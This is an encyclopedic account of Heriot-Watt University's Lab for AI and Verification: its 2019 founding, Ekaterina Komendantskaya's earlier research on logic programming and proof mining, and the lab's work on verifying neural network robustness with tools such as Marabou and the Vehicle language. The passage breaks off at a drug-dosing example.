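# The Heriot-Watt Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV): founding, members and history

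## What is the Lab for AI and Verification, and why was it founded?

The Lab for AI and Verification (LAIV) is a research group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. Its members apply formal verification to artificial intelligence, especially neural networks. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, a logician and computer scientist, launched the lab in March 2019 and leads it. The University of Southampton lists her as a professor both there and at Heriot-Watt (*Professor Ekaterina Komendantskaya*).

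In *Lab For AI Verification (LAIV)*, Heriot-Watt University explains the lab's purpose in terms of trust. People need some reason to rely on phones that learn to recognise their owners' voices and car navigators that plan routes. Formal verification has traditionally dealt with trust in computer systems, so the university argues that AI and formal verification have to meet.

Within Heriot-Watt, the lab belongs to the Dependable Systems Group, whose researchers work on making computer systems reliable. Heriot-Watt University's *Research areas* lists LAIV there alongside cyber security, type systems and parallel functional programming. LAIV looks more like a named shared interest within the group than a separate unit with its own staff. The lab and the group have merged their seminars, according to Heriot-Watt University's *Dependable Systems Group (DSG)*, and several of the people listed under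 LAIV on the group's poster, *Dependable Systems Group*, also appear under its other headings.

### Neural networks and robustness

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, write it as N : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are a score for each class of object. The network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a set of examples.

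One neuron is enough for a toy network, and the lab's early talks and papers rely on one that should compute the logical "and" of two inputs. One solution is

S(−0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), where S(z) = 1 if z ≥ 0, and S(z) = 0 otherwise.

When both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.1 and the output is 1. When only one is 1, the sum is −0.4 and the output is 0. Infinitely many other weights would give the same outputs.

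In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can make a large neural network give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues give one in *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019). A network correctly classifies a handwritten 0, but after a seemingly insignificant perturbation it classifies the image as a 3, with 92% confidence. For a network f and an input x, the attacker looks for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) differs from f(x). Attacks made for one network often work on another, so the problem is hard to avoid by switching models.

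Testing offers limited protection here because it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas formal verification covers all the allowed inputs at once. In Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars*, Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Matthew Daggitt compare verification to proving that x + y = y + x without trying every value of x and y. Verification needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property the system must satisfy.

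Specifications are hard to write for networks. An ordinary program has parts that mean something to its author, who can state what each part should do. In a network, only the inputs and outputs have a clear meaning, and nobody has a formula for "picture of a 3". Researchers therefore often fall back on a more modest property called robustness. They take an input x̂ whose correct class they know, and consider every input within a distance ε of it:

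B(x̂, ε) = {x ∈ ℝⁿ : ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The network is robust at x̂ if it assigns every point of this "ε-ball" to the same class as x̂.

To illustrate the check on the toy neuron, Komendantskaya and colleagues let each input differ from 1 by at most ε = 0.1 and require the output to stay at 1. The worst case is the pair (0.9, 0.9), where the sum is −0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 0, just enough for an output of 1. With any larger ε, the property fails.

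A network can be robust around one point and still be incorrect. The July 2019 paper also contains a neuron that a Python program had trained on the "and" examples, with a sum of roughly −0.184 + 0.194x₁ + 0.195x₂. The paper proves that the output is 1 whenever both inputs are at least 0.7, which is correct, since the sum is already about 0.09 at (0.7, 0.7). But the sum is also positive at (1, 0), at about 0.01, so the threshold function gives 1 there too. With the weights as printed, the neuron computes "or". The proof is still valid because the specification covers only the case in which both inputs are high.

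### Solvers and provers

Two kinds of software can produce such proofs. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, automatically decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To check the toy neuron, a user would ask the solver for two inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 that give the output 0. If the solver proves that none exist, the neuron is robust in that region. If some exist, it can return them as a counterexample.

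Neural network verifiers, such as Marabou, are solvers specialised for questions of this kind. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a verification method in 2010, though Komendantskaya and colleagues date the first attempts to 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues presented the solver Reluplex and Xiaowei Huang and colleagues presented a method based on Z3. The field grew rapidly after 2017. Network size remains the main obstacle. De Palma, of the London School of Economics, treats verification as an optimisation problem over the whole trained network, and considers specialised network design crucial for verifying even moderately sized networks.

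With an interactive theorem prover (ITP), by contrast, a person writes the proof and the machine checks each step. Examples are Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq). These proofs take more human labour, but they can establish much more general statements, such as how well a learning algorithm will perform on unseen data. They can also cover the machine that contains the neural network. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Komendantskaya assigns the neural parts of a drone or medical device to specialised solvers and the model of its physical behaviour to a theorem prover.

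### The launch

Komendantskaya (2019) described the new lab in *Verification of Neural Networks for the masses*, a talk she gave on 28 May 2019, about two months after the lab's launch. She called it a "grass-route" lab (her spelling) that had quickly grown to 12 people: five academic staff, four PhD students and three MSc students, not counting a number of collaborators.

The July 2019 paper supplies some likely names. Its six authors, all at Heriot-Watt, were Komendantskaya, Rob Stewart, Kirsy Duncan, Daniel Kienitz, Pierre Le Hen and Pascal Bacchus. Kienitz and Le Hen were MSc students whose projects on network verification Komendantskaya supervised. The paper is not a membership list, though, and the other six of the twelve are harder to identify.

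The lab's funding also fits the description "grass-roots". The paper acknowledges a doctoral scholarship and a platform grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. According to the list in Komendantskaya's *My Research interests*, the platform grant started in 2015 and was for research on mathematical reasoning. Her first listed grant for the security of neural networks began only in November 2019.

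### Two accounts of the reason

In the July 2019 paper, Komendantskaya and colleagues trace the lab's origin to MSc students. Heriot-Watt had opened more than a dozen MSc degrees in AI and robotics, with courses ranging from planning languages to deep neural networks, but verification was not a routine part of them. Yet the 2018–19 intake showed "a surging interest" in verification as a dissertation subject. These students had to learn the field while writing their dissertations, and the lab was meant to make up for the missing courses.

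In the May talk, Komendantskaya argued that mass education could not meet the demand from students and industry because no mature, easy-to-use tools existed. Dozens of papers on network verification had appeared, but researchers who used Python and Z3 worked in different languages from those who used theorem provers, and neither group had a developed infrastructure. Even individual projects with top students ran into difficulties.

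Heriot-Watt University describes the lab's purpose with a different emphasis. It says the lab was initially intended "to provide a local hub" where robotics researchers and research students from the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and the National Robotarium could meet computer scientists, logicians and programming-language experts interested in verifying AI.

Both were large compared with a lab of 12. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Annual Review 2018/2019* (2019) described the centre as a £120 million joint venture between Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh, with 50 principal investigators from 12 research groups and institutes. The £26 million Robotarium was part of the centre, but in March 2019 it did not yet have its building. A regional funding committee had approved the business case in December 2018, and the opening was planned for 2021. So at the start, the people a hub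 could bring in were mostly the centre's existing researchers and students.

The two accounts are compatible. In the May 2019 talk, Komendantskaya said the lab was first launched to support MSc and PhD research by AI and robotics students, which covers the MSc dissertations as well as the research students in the university's version. In 2020 she and her colleagues combined the two accounts, saying the lab was meant to gather local expertise in AI, programming languages and verification, and to respond to demand in the Robotarium and the Centre for Robotics.

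The accounts differ in emphasis. The sources from the first months give the most weight to students. The university's text, which describes a hub for researchers, was written later, since it mentions how the lab's projects widened after the launch, and its description fits what the lab had become by then. The earlier version is probably closer to what prompted the launch. However, all these accounts come from the lab or its university.

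### What the lab did at first

The early work centred on supervising dissertations. Kienitz and Le Hen both studied the properties of networks that Huang and colleagues had examined in 2017. Huang's group had published its software, which gave the two students substantial code to analyse. Komendantskaya and colleagues thought such projects were challenging enough for strong MSc students but possibly unsuitable for average ones, who might lose heart while debugging complex code. They planned simple exercises with Python and Z3 for a wider group, to start in 2019–20 in Heriot-Watt's MSc course on data mining and machine learning. They also compared the tools available to students, and this comparison shaped the lab's later technical work.

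Reading groups and seminars covered what the degrees did not teach. The seminars came to serve a broader audience than MSc students. Heriot-Watt University's *Lab for AI Verification Seminars* describes them as a forum for experts in AI, machine learning, verification, programming languages, security and law, and names Muhammad Najib as organiser. Some talks were advanced. In October 2021, for example, Radu Mardare of the University of Strathclyde gave an online tutorial on quantitative equational reasoning, which replaces equations between terms with bounds on the distance between them. A year later the team behind AISEC, a research project that LAIV led, apologised for letting the seminar announcements lapse, though the talks had continued and recordings of some were online (AISEC, 2024).

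The first of the three research topics Komendantskaya listed in May 2019 was the verification of AI planning languages. A planner takes an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Existing planning tools could test a plan but not prove it correct. Alasdair Hill had been working on this problem in a Heriot-Watt PhD since September 2017, before the lab existed. UKRI's *Formal Verification of Artificial Intelligence Planning Languages* records that Hill built a system in Agda in which the planning problem becomes a type and the plan becomes a program. If Agda accepts the program as having that type, the plan is correct, and the program serves as the evidence.

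Neural networks were the second topic and soon the main one. Komendantskaya saw no difference in principle between verifying a network and verifying any other program, but she noted several practical differences. A network is learned from data instead of written by a programmer, its outputs are statistical, and it works with real numbers, which many theorem provers handle awkwardly. By 2020 she and her colleagues had added that networks have a huge number of parameters and that verification is undecidable for non-linear functions, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They also warned that a network which passes verification may be hard to find, so training and verification have to go together.

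The third topic is the reverse, machine learning for verification. A program looks for statistical patterns in proofs that people have already written, to help them with new ones. Komendantskaya had held research grants for this work since 2012, seven years before she launched the lab.

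## What did Komendantskaya work on before the lab?

Komendantskaya had combined logic with neural networks since her PhD. Her early work used networks to carry out logical deduction, whereas at the lab she uses logic to check networks.

### From Cork to Heriot-Watt

Komendantskaya completed her thesis, *Learning and Deduction in Neural Networks and Logic*, in 2007 in the mathematics department of University College Cork. The thesis belongs to a line of research that turns logic programs into neural networks. In *Neurons or Symbols* (2009), Komendantskaya illustrates the method with a program containing the facts A and B and the rule "C holds if A and B hold". The network has a neuron for each statement. The neurons for A and B switch on in the first pass, and their signals switch on C in the second. The network has then computed everything that follows from the program. Her own work in 2007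 extended this method to logics with more than two truth values, using a neuron for each pairing of a statement with a possible value.

She then spent 13 months at INRIA, the French computer science institute, in Sophia-Antipolis, working on recursive and corecursive functions. Her supervisor was Yves Bertot, whose team helped develop the theorem prover Coq (now Rocq), according to her list of posts and grants. A recursive function consumes a finite input and must stop, while a corecursive function produces an infinite output, such as an endless stream of numbers, and must continue. Coq accepts a corecursive function only if a check of its text confirms that every step yields some output. Some well-behaved functions fail this check, and in a 2008 paper Bertot and Komendantskaya handled them by separating their inductive and coinductive parts.

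From October 2008 to September 2011 she held an EPSRC fellowship worth £117,577, according to the University of St Andrews' *Computational Logic in Artificial Neural Networks*. She aimed to develop a neural network that could run logic programs (Heriot-Watt University's *CLANN agenda*). In the 2009 paper, she argued that existing networks could not do this because they handled only the truth values of statements and could not work with variables or construct a proof.

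Her alternative was to encode the symbols as numbers and use a learning rule to carry out the reasoning. To make P(x) equal to P(a), for example, the network compares the two formulas symbol by symbol. The only error is where one has x and the other has a. Ordinary error correction then changes the code for x into the code for a. This is unification, the step of filling in variables until two formulas match. She conceded that learning alone was not enough, because the network also needs a symbolic rule that allows replacing x with a but never a with x.

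Komendantskaya began the fellowship at St Andrews and continued it at the University of Dundee (Komendantskaya's *CLANN in Dundee*). According to her grant list, she was at St Andrews in October 2009 and at Dundee by the summer of 2010. She was a lecturer and then a reader at Dundee (Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Prof. Ekaterina Komendantskaya*). An EPSRC First Grant, "Machine-Learning Coalgebraic Automated Proofs", covered both main lines of her Dundee research from 2012 to 2014. She also had a £10,000 grant with Jónathan Heras for machine learning in industrial theorem proving, and a larger EPSRC grant, from 2013, for logic programming and type inference.

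Komendantskaya moved from Dundee to Heriot-Watt in 2016, most likely around 1 March. For the larger grant, *Coalgebraic Logic Programming for Type Inference*, UKRI lists an award of £280,590 that ended at Dundee on 29 February 2016 and a transferred award of £65,323 that began the next day. A paper from November 2015 gives her address as Dundee, and one from August 2016 gives it as Heriot-Watt.

### Programs that never finish

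Much of the Dundee work concerned logic programs that run forever. A logic program is a list of facts and rules from which a computer derives answers to queries. This one describes endless streams of bits:

```
bit(0).
bit(1).
stream(cons(X, Y)) :- bit(X), stream(Y).
```

The last line means that cons(X, Y), a sequence with first element X and remainder Y, is a stream if X is a bit and Y is a stream. The program has no rule for an empty stream.

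The standard procedure, SLD-resolution, takes a goal and looks for a fact or rule whose left-hand side it can unify with that goal. It then replaces the goal with the rule's conditions, and it succeeds when no goals remain. For the query stream(Z), it proceeds as follows:

1. stream(Z) unifies with the last rule if Z = cons(X, Y). The new goals are bit(X) and stream(Y).
2. bit(X) unifies with the fact bit(0), so X = 0. The goal stream(Y) remains.
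3. stream(Y) is the original query with a different variable. The same steps give Y = cons(0, Y₁) and leave stream(Y₁).

The list of goals never becomes empty. Under the traditional reading, a program means whatever it can derive in finitely many steps, so this program contains no streams. Yet after n rounds the computer has computed the first n digits of Z, so it reaches any given digit in finite time. Researchers call such a computation productive. Coinduction gives the program a suitable meaning, the largest set of finite and infinite objects that fits the rules, which includes every infinite sequence of bits.

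Many endless computations are useless, however. In *A Productivity Checker for Logic Programming* (2016), Komendantskaya, Johann and Schmidt compare the rules p(X) :- p(X) and p(f(X)) :- p(X). Both run forever on the query p(X), but the first never fills in any part of X, while the second builds the infinite term f(f(f(…))).

An earlier system, CoLP, which Gopal Gupta, Luke Simon and colleagues introduced in 2007, stops when a goal unifies with a previous one. On the stream query it notices that stream(Y) repeats stream(Z) and returns Z = cons(0, Z), a finite description of an endless run of zeros. But the programmer has to label every predicate as inductive or coinductive in advance, and some predicates need both readings. CoLP also reports success on some loops that produce nothing. And it cannot handle streams that never repeat, such as the numbers 0, 1, 2, … from this rule, where s(X)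 stands for X + 1:

```
from(X, cons(X, Y)) :- from(s(X), Y).
```

The successive goals contain 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on. No two of them unify, so CoLP never stops.

Komendantskaya, Power and Schmidt (2013), in *Coalgebraic Logic Programming*, took a different approach. John Power, of the University of Bath, had earlier led a grant on category theory and computation with Anthony Seda of Cork, and Komendantskaya lists it among her own early funding. Coalgebra is a branch of mathematics that describes a system by what one can observe of it at each step. For a program without variables, the coalgebra is a function

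p : At → P_f(P_f(At)),

where At is the set of atomic statements and P_f gives the finite subsets of a set. The function sends each statement to the possible sets of conditions for proving it. A fact goes to {∅}, since it has one proof with no conditions, and a statement with no rule goes to ∅. Applying p again and again produces a tree of all the possible derivations.

Programs with variables needed more complex mathematics, which led to a new algorithm, CoALP. It separates unification from matching, which can fill in variables in the rule but not in the goal. CoALP first expands a goal as far as matching allows. For stream(Z), the tree has a single node, because every usable rule would require a value for Z. Unification then sets Z = cons(X, Y), and the new tree branches into bit(X) and stream(Y) before it stops again. Setting X = 0 closes one branch, and Y = cons(X₁, Y₁) extends the other.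 The infinite computation becomes an endless sequence of finite trees, each of which a user can inspect.

CoALP needs no labels, and it can expand the branches of a tree in parallel, which is hard to do soundly with full unification. Komendantskaya and her co-authors proved CoALP sound and complete for their coalgebraic semantics. However, some programs produce infinite trees. For example, the rule connected(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y) produces one because its last condition immediately matches the rule again.

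In *Structural Resolution*, Komendantskaya, Johann and Schmidt (2015) used this difference to define a productive program as one for which every tree that matching alone can build is finite. They proved that, for such programs, the new method computes the same infinite answers as unending SLD-resolution. The 2016 checker tests for productivity automatically. In the counting program, the first argument grows from X to s(X), but the second shrinks from cons(X, Y) to Y, which is enough to show that matching stops. The checker can confirm that a program is productive, but it misses some productive programs because no algorithm can decide every case.

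### Proofs that a compiler can run

The intended application was type inference, in which a compiler works out the types in a program. In the language Haskell, a programmer can declare that two pairs are comparable if their components are. Such a declaration has the same form as a rule in a logic program. The compiler's proof that a type is comparable is also the code that compares its values, so it isn't enough to know that a proof exists.

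Some of these proofs are circular. Lists of odd length refer to lists of even length and vice versa, so the search for a way to compare one leads to the other and back again. Compilers can detect the repeated goal and build code that calls itself. Fu, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2015), in *Proof Relevant Corecursive Resolution*, dealt with cases in which the goal grows and never repeats. One of their examples has three rules:

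- Q(Z) holds.
- Q(G x) holds if Q(x) holds.
- Q(S x) holds if Q(x) and Q(S(G x)) hold.

The goal Q(S Z) leads to Q(S(G Z)), then Q(S(G(G Z))), and so on. They solve this by proving a more general lemma, "if Q(x) then Q(S x)", and allowing the lemma to be used in its own proof once a rule has been applied. Suppose Q(C) holds. To prove Q(S C), the third rule requires Q(C), which is given, and Q(S(G C)). The lemma reduces Q(S(G C)) to Q(G C), which follows from Q(C) by the second rule. With the lemma, Q(S Z) has a finite proof.

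The standard Haskell compiler, GHC, failed with an overflow error on a comparable problem with a tree type, even when the program only compared two finite trees. Fu and colleagues built their method into a small functional language and presented it at a conference in Japan in March 2016. The method's weak point is that they have only a heuristic for choosing the lemma.

The grant proposal promised an interpreter and a compiler ready for industrial use within three years. UKRI lists more modest results: an open-source interpreter for CoALP, academic papers, and discussions with Claudio Russo of Microsoft Research about using the algorithms in his software.

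By then several methods existed for different kinds of loop, but there was no common theory. In *Coinduction in Uniform* (2018), Basold, Komendantskaya and Li set out to provide one. They presented the work in Prague in April 2019, just after the lab's launch. They pointed out that CoLP fails to prove p(a) from the rule p(X) :- p(f(X)), although p(a) belongs to the program's coinductive meaning. They also wanted proofs with computational content, as in Haskell, and a treatment of streams that never repeat.

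Their framework adds a coinduction rule to an existing theory of proof search by Dale Miller and colleagues. It comes in eight versions, which differ in the formulas and infinite terms they allow. The counting stream needs the strongest version. The stream that starts at x and counts upwards is F(x) = cons(x, F(s(x))). To prove that from(x, F(x)) holds for every x, one assumes it as a hypothesis and unfolds F(x) once. The program's rule then reduces the goal to from(s(x), F(s(x))), which is the hypothesis with s(x) in place of x, and this completes the proof. As in the earlier method, one may use the hypothesis only after applying a rule, because otherwise one could prove any statement by assuming it.

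Heriot-Watt University lists theses on these subjects by two of her PhD students there. Yue Li's *A Proof-Theoretic Approach to Coinduction in Horn Clause Logic* (2019) is part of the work on the common theory. Frantisek Farka's *Proof-relevant resolution* (2021) continued the work on proofs as programs.

### Learning from old proofs

The other Dundee project grew out of the neural network fellowship. In 2012 Komendantskaya and K. Lichota published a paper on networks that recognise patterns in proofs. *Machine Learning in Proof General* (Komendantskaya, Heras and Grov, 2012) described ML4PG, an add-on for an editor used to write Coq proofs. Heras worked at Dundee and Gudmund Grov at Heriot-Watt.

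A Coq user builds a proof from commands called tactics, such as "induction" or "simplify". Libraries contain thousands of finished proofs, some of which may resemble the one the user is stuck on. Coq's own search commands require the user to know what to look for, while ML4PG groups similar proofs without being given a pattern.

While Coq compiles a library, ML4PG collects features of each proof at three levels. At the goal level, it records six properties of each of the first five proof steps, for 30 features in total: the tactics, their number, the types of their arguments, whether those arguments are hypotheses or lemmas, the main symbol of the goal, and the number of subgoals left. At the tactic level, it records how the proof uses each common tactic. At the proof tree level, it records how the proof branches, down to a depth of five. It then converts the entries into a list of numbers.

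The user picks one of the levels and a clustering algorithm from MATLAB or Weka, two data-analysis packages. The algorithm groups proofs whose numbers are similar, and a "granularity" setting from 1 to 5 controls the number of groups. The algorithms start from random examples and their results vary, so ML4PG runs the chosen one 200 times. It discards poorly separated groups and keeps those that recur in at least 5%, 15% or 30% of runs, depending on the user's setting. ML4PG then shows the user the names of lemmas with similar proofs. A bad hint can waste time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass because Coq still checks the user's proof.

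The groups are not always the obvious ones. In one test, the proof of 2(0 + 1 + … + n) = n(n + 1) shared 27 of the 30 goal features with a proof about the product 1 × 2 × … × n, but only 11 with a proof about the sum of the odd numbers.

Heras and Komendantskaya (2013) tried ML4PG on a larger problem in *Recycling Proof Patterns in Coq*. They imagined a team that had verified Java bytecode for multiplication, powers and exponentiation, and a newcomer who had to do the same for factorial. The newcomer has to prove that a version of the function which keeps a running product computes n!, and gets stuck after one step. ML4PG picked out a group of four from a library of 147 lemmas: the factorial lemma and its counterparts for the other three functions. The finished proofs all begin with a more general lemma that covers any starting value of the running result. For factorial, the general lemma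 is that starting at a gives a × n!, and the newcomer then sets a = 1.

That result came from one algorithm, K-means, at granularity 3. At granularity 4 the group shrank to two lemmas, at 5 it disappeared, and at 1 it had 30 lemmas but not the one for exponentiation. The newcomer was imaginary, and Heras and Komendantskaya wrote the proofs and chose the test themselves. The case therefore shows that ML4PG can find a pattern its makers knew was there, but not that real users finish proofs faster. The two had set no numerical target for that.

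They also acknowledged that ML4PG cannot guarantee that it will find a useful group, and that users may see no reason for a grouping or find it irrelevant. It works best within one person's libraries, because people have different proof styles. In *Proof-Pattern Search in Coq/SSReflect*, Heras and Komendantskaya (2014) raised a more basic objection, that a sequence of tactics leaves out much of what matters in a proof, such as the definitions behind it. Their new version also clustered definitions, types and lemma statements. It divided long proofs into short patches instead of looking only at the first five steps, and showed users which features a group had in common.

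With Moa Johansson and Ewen Maclean, they also built an extension for ACL2, a prover with a simpler logic, and presented it in December 2013. This one uses clustering to find a proved theorem similar to the current one, then proposes a new lemma by analogy with a lemma that helped in the older proof. For example, it might use the rule a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c to propose a − (b + c) = (a − b) − c. Heras and Komendantskaya expected the method to be hard to transfer to Coq, whose language is much richer.

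By 2026, AI systems had gone far beyond such hints and were writing complete proofs for provers such as Lean to check, including proofs of problems that had been open for decades. The Interactive Theorem Proving conference in Lisbon in July 2026 had special sessions on AI in mathematics and formal proofs, which Komendantskaya advertised on her home page.

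## How did the lab get from student exercises to the Vehicle language?

In July 2019, Komendantskaya and colleagues compared tools that MSc students could use to verify a neural network. They used three of the tools for roughly the same task, which was to show that the neuron trained on the "and" examples outputs 1 when both inputs are at least 0.7.

### Three tools, one neuron

Python with Z3 was the easiest choice for students, who already knew Python. But Z3 cannot analyse the neuron itself, because the neuron is a Python object. Z3 only generates inputs that meet the constraints, and Python then tests the neuron on each one. To make sure the process stops, the student limits Z3 to a finite grid of inputs and proves on paper that checking the grid points is enough to rule out wrong answers between them.

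This is easy to get wrong. In the printed exercise, each input is supposed to range from 0.7 to 1.5, but the grid stops at 0.95, so the program tries 36 pairs and never reaches (1, 1), the only pair in the training data whose answer is 1. Converting numbers between the two systems is also error-prone. When Komendantskaya and colleagues asked Z3 for 10 decimal places instead of 20, it marked the shortened number with a question mark and Python crashed.

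In Coq, they defined the neuron in the prover's own language, so their proofs were about the neuron itself. They could prove general facts, such as that every neuron of this type outputs only 0 or 1. But real numbers were awkward in Coq, so they used fractions and rounded the weights and the bias to 2/10. When they asked for the output at (1, 1), Coq printed a few hundred lines of half-evaluated code. A direct proof that this output is 1 was infeasible.

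F*, a Microsoft language that combines a rich type system with Z3, did best. It has usable real numbers, and it can translate a statement about the neuron directly into a Z3 query. A one-line statement covered all real inputs from 0.7 upwards, and Z3 proved it automatically.

Yet the trained neuron computes "or", and F* accepts it because the property is too weak to rule this out. F* would also reject a correct "and" neuron. With the sum −0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, the inputs (0.7, 0.7) give −0.2, so the output is 0. The proof shows only that a neuron satisfies the property, which here does not correctly specify "and".

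### Four obstacles

In their 2020 talk, Komendantskaya and colleagues described four obstacles to getting from one neuron to a useful network and proposed a way around each.

- **The parts of a network have no clear meaning.** They proposed stating requirements on the inputs and outputs as refinement types, which are data types with a logical condition attached. The toy neuron becomes a function from two real numbers within ε of 1 to a real number equal to 1. Python trains the network and exports it to F*, and if F* accepts the type, the network is robust in that region.
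- **Networks are large.** A small classifier for handwritten digits has 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. That makes 784 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 10 + 10 = 101,770 parameters. They suggested shrinking the network and retraining it, among other methods.
- **Many activation functions are non-linear.** Z3 can deal with linear arithmetic and some multiplication, but not with exponentials. Another solver, MetiTarski, can handle exponentials with four or five variables, while networks need hundreds. Their answer was to approximate the curves with straight lines.
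- **Most trained networks fail the check.** The remedy is to build the property into the training.

Shrinking or straightening a network produces a different network, so Komendantskaya and colleagues warned that one "can verify a different object". They therefore treated verification as a loop, which they called continuous verification. Developers train a network, check it, change either the network or the constraints, and repeat.

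### Which kind of robustness?

The loop only makes sense if training and checking aim at the same property. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, pointed out that existing training methods rested on different definitions of robustness, often unstated. They presented the study at CAV 2022, a major verification conference. For every input x within ε of a known example x̂, the four definitions require the following:

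- **Classification robustness:** the network gives x the correct class.
- **Strong classification robustness:** the score of the correct class stays above a threshold η, such as 0.52.
- **Standard robustness:** the output moves by at most a fixed amount, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.
- **Lipschitz robustness:** the output moves at most in proportion to the input, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖.

To train a network to satisfy a property, they minimised the usual measure of error plus a penalty for violating the property. This works for every definition except the first, which involves picking the class with the largest score, because that operation is not smooth, as this kind of training requires. They trained small networks on pictures of clothes and of German traffic signs, then used Marabou to check 200 test images from each set. The table gives the percentage of images for which the property held.

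| Trained for | Standard robustness: clothes | Standard robustness: signs | Classification robustness: clothes | Classification robustness: signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong classification robustness | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard robustness | 65.8 | 24.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 100.0 | 97.0 | 34.0 | 4.5 |

No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image, but training for it was the best way to obtain standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues recommend training for a stronger property than the one to be verified. Their settings help explain the size of the effect, since with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 the Lipschitz penalty allowed the output to move by at most 1, while the standard test allowed 10.

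The result also depends heavily on the definition. In the last row, the clothes network passed the standard test on every image but kept the correct class throughout the ε-ball for only 34%. Casadio and colleagues nevertheless advise against the two class-based definitions. If a network classifies an image as a 7 with 51% confidence, a tiny drop to 49% can change the class, while a suspicious jump to 91% does not. The objection is fair for borderline images, but a driver would care more about whether the car still recognises a stop sign than about how much its scores changed.

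The study also showed the limits of testing. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random points near the images instead of using Marabou, standard robustness appeared to hold 100% of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time.

### One specification, three uses

In practice, researchers often wrote the property once for training and again for the verifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, report that the two versions have disagreed even for simple robustness. They want a single language that compiles to both. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, had already introduced the lab's attempt at one. Their first version connected Marabou to Agda, and training came later. From one specification, Vehicle now produces:

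- a penalty for training the network in standard machine learning software;
- queries for Marabou, which checks the trained network;
- a file for a theorem prover, which states the verified property and presents the network as a function whose inside is hidden.

The network stays in a file in ONNX, a standard exchange format. Vehicle stores the verification result with a digital fingerprint of that file. The prover can then check that the network has not changed, without repeating a verification that may take hours or days.

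The lab had also tried putting networks inside a prover. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) presented a library for this in Imandra, an industrial prover first designed for checking financial systems. By 2026, Komendantskaya and her co-authors considered that route impractical for realistic networks. Attempts in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra had all run into scaling problems and supported only three kinds of network operation, while the machine learning library PyTorch has about 3,500.

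### Keeping a car on the road

The standard Vehicle example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 units to each side of the centre line. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading x₁ and the previous reading x₂, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

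In the 2026 paper, Komendantskaya and her co-authors write such a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, they look for a property ψ of the network alone and prove two things:

ψ(N) and, for all f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

Marabou proves the first part about the actual network. A person proves the second part in a theorem prover, for any function f that satisfies ψ. For the car, ψ requires that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

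|N(x₁, x₂) + 2x₁ − x₂| < 1.25.

Marabou looks for a counterexample in which the expression inside the bars is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. If it finds none, ψ(N) holds.

The second part takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the car's previous position and p′ its current one. If the wind did not change again, the next position would be 2p′ − p + N(x₁, x₂), because the car would repeat its last movement with the network's correction added. Using sensor readings in place of the true positions introduces an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Together with the 1.25 from ψ, this puts the next position less than 2 from the centre if the wind stays the same. A change in the wind adds at most 1, so the car stays within 3. Its next reading is then within 3.25, so ψ applies again and the same argument holds for every later step.

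This "forever" guarantee is the main advantage over automated tools that analyse the network and the physics together. According to Komendantskaya and her co-authors, those tools usually give guarantees for a limited period, rarely more than a few hundred steps. Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already split a proof in a similar way, but joined the two halves by hand.

The car's network has over 20,000 nodes, and Daggitt and colleagues compare this with the 10 or 20 nodes in recent Coq work. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Coq work, since Agda never has to process the network. They also admit that the network is "complete overkill" for the task, because the formula −2x₁ + x₂ would satisfy ψ on its own.

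### Four provers and a drug

The 2026 paper extends Vehicle from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and gives the car proof in all four provers. One difficulty was that some provers distinguish between a condition a program can compute, such as x ≤ 0, and a statement that needs a proof, such as one about every possible input. Vehicle uses a single type for both so that machine learning users don't have to deal with the distinction, and its compiler infers from context which one the prover requires.

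Komendantskaya and her co-authors put the average at 775 lines of prover code per system, although their figures for the four systems average closer to 870. Isabelle/HOL needed only 178 lines because it already had a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks use, while Imandra needed 1,739. The code that connects Vehicle to training and verification tools, which every prover can share, is far larger, at roughly 64,000 lines.

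A more demanding test was the dosing of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, set out to prove that a network choosing the doses never takes a patient above a safe concentration, C_safe. They model the concentration at time t after a single dose D as

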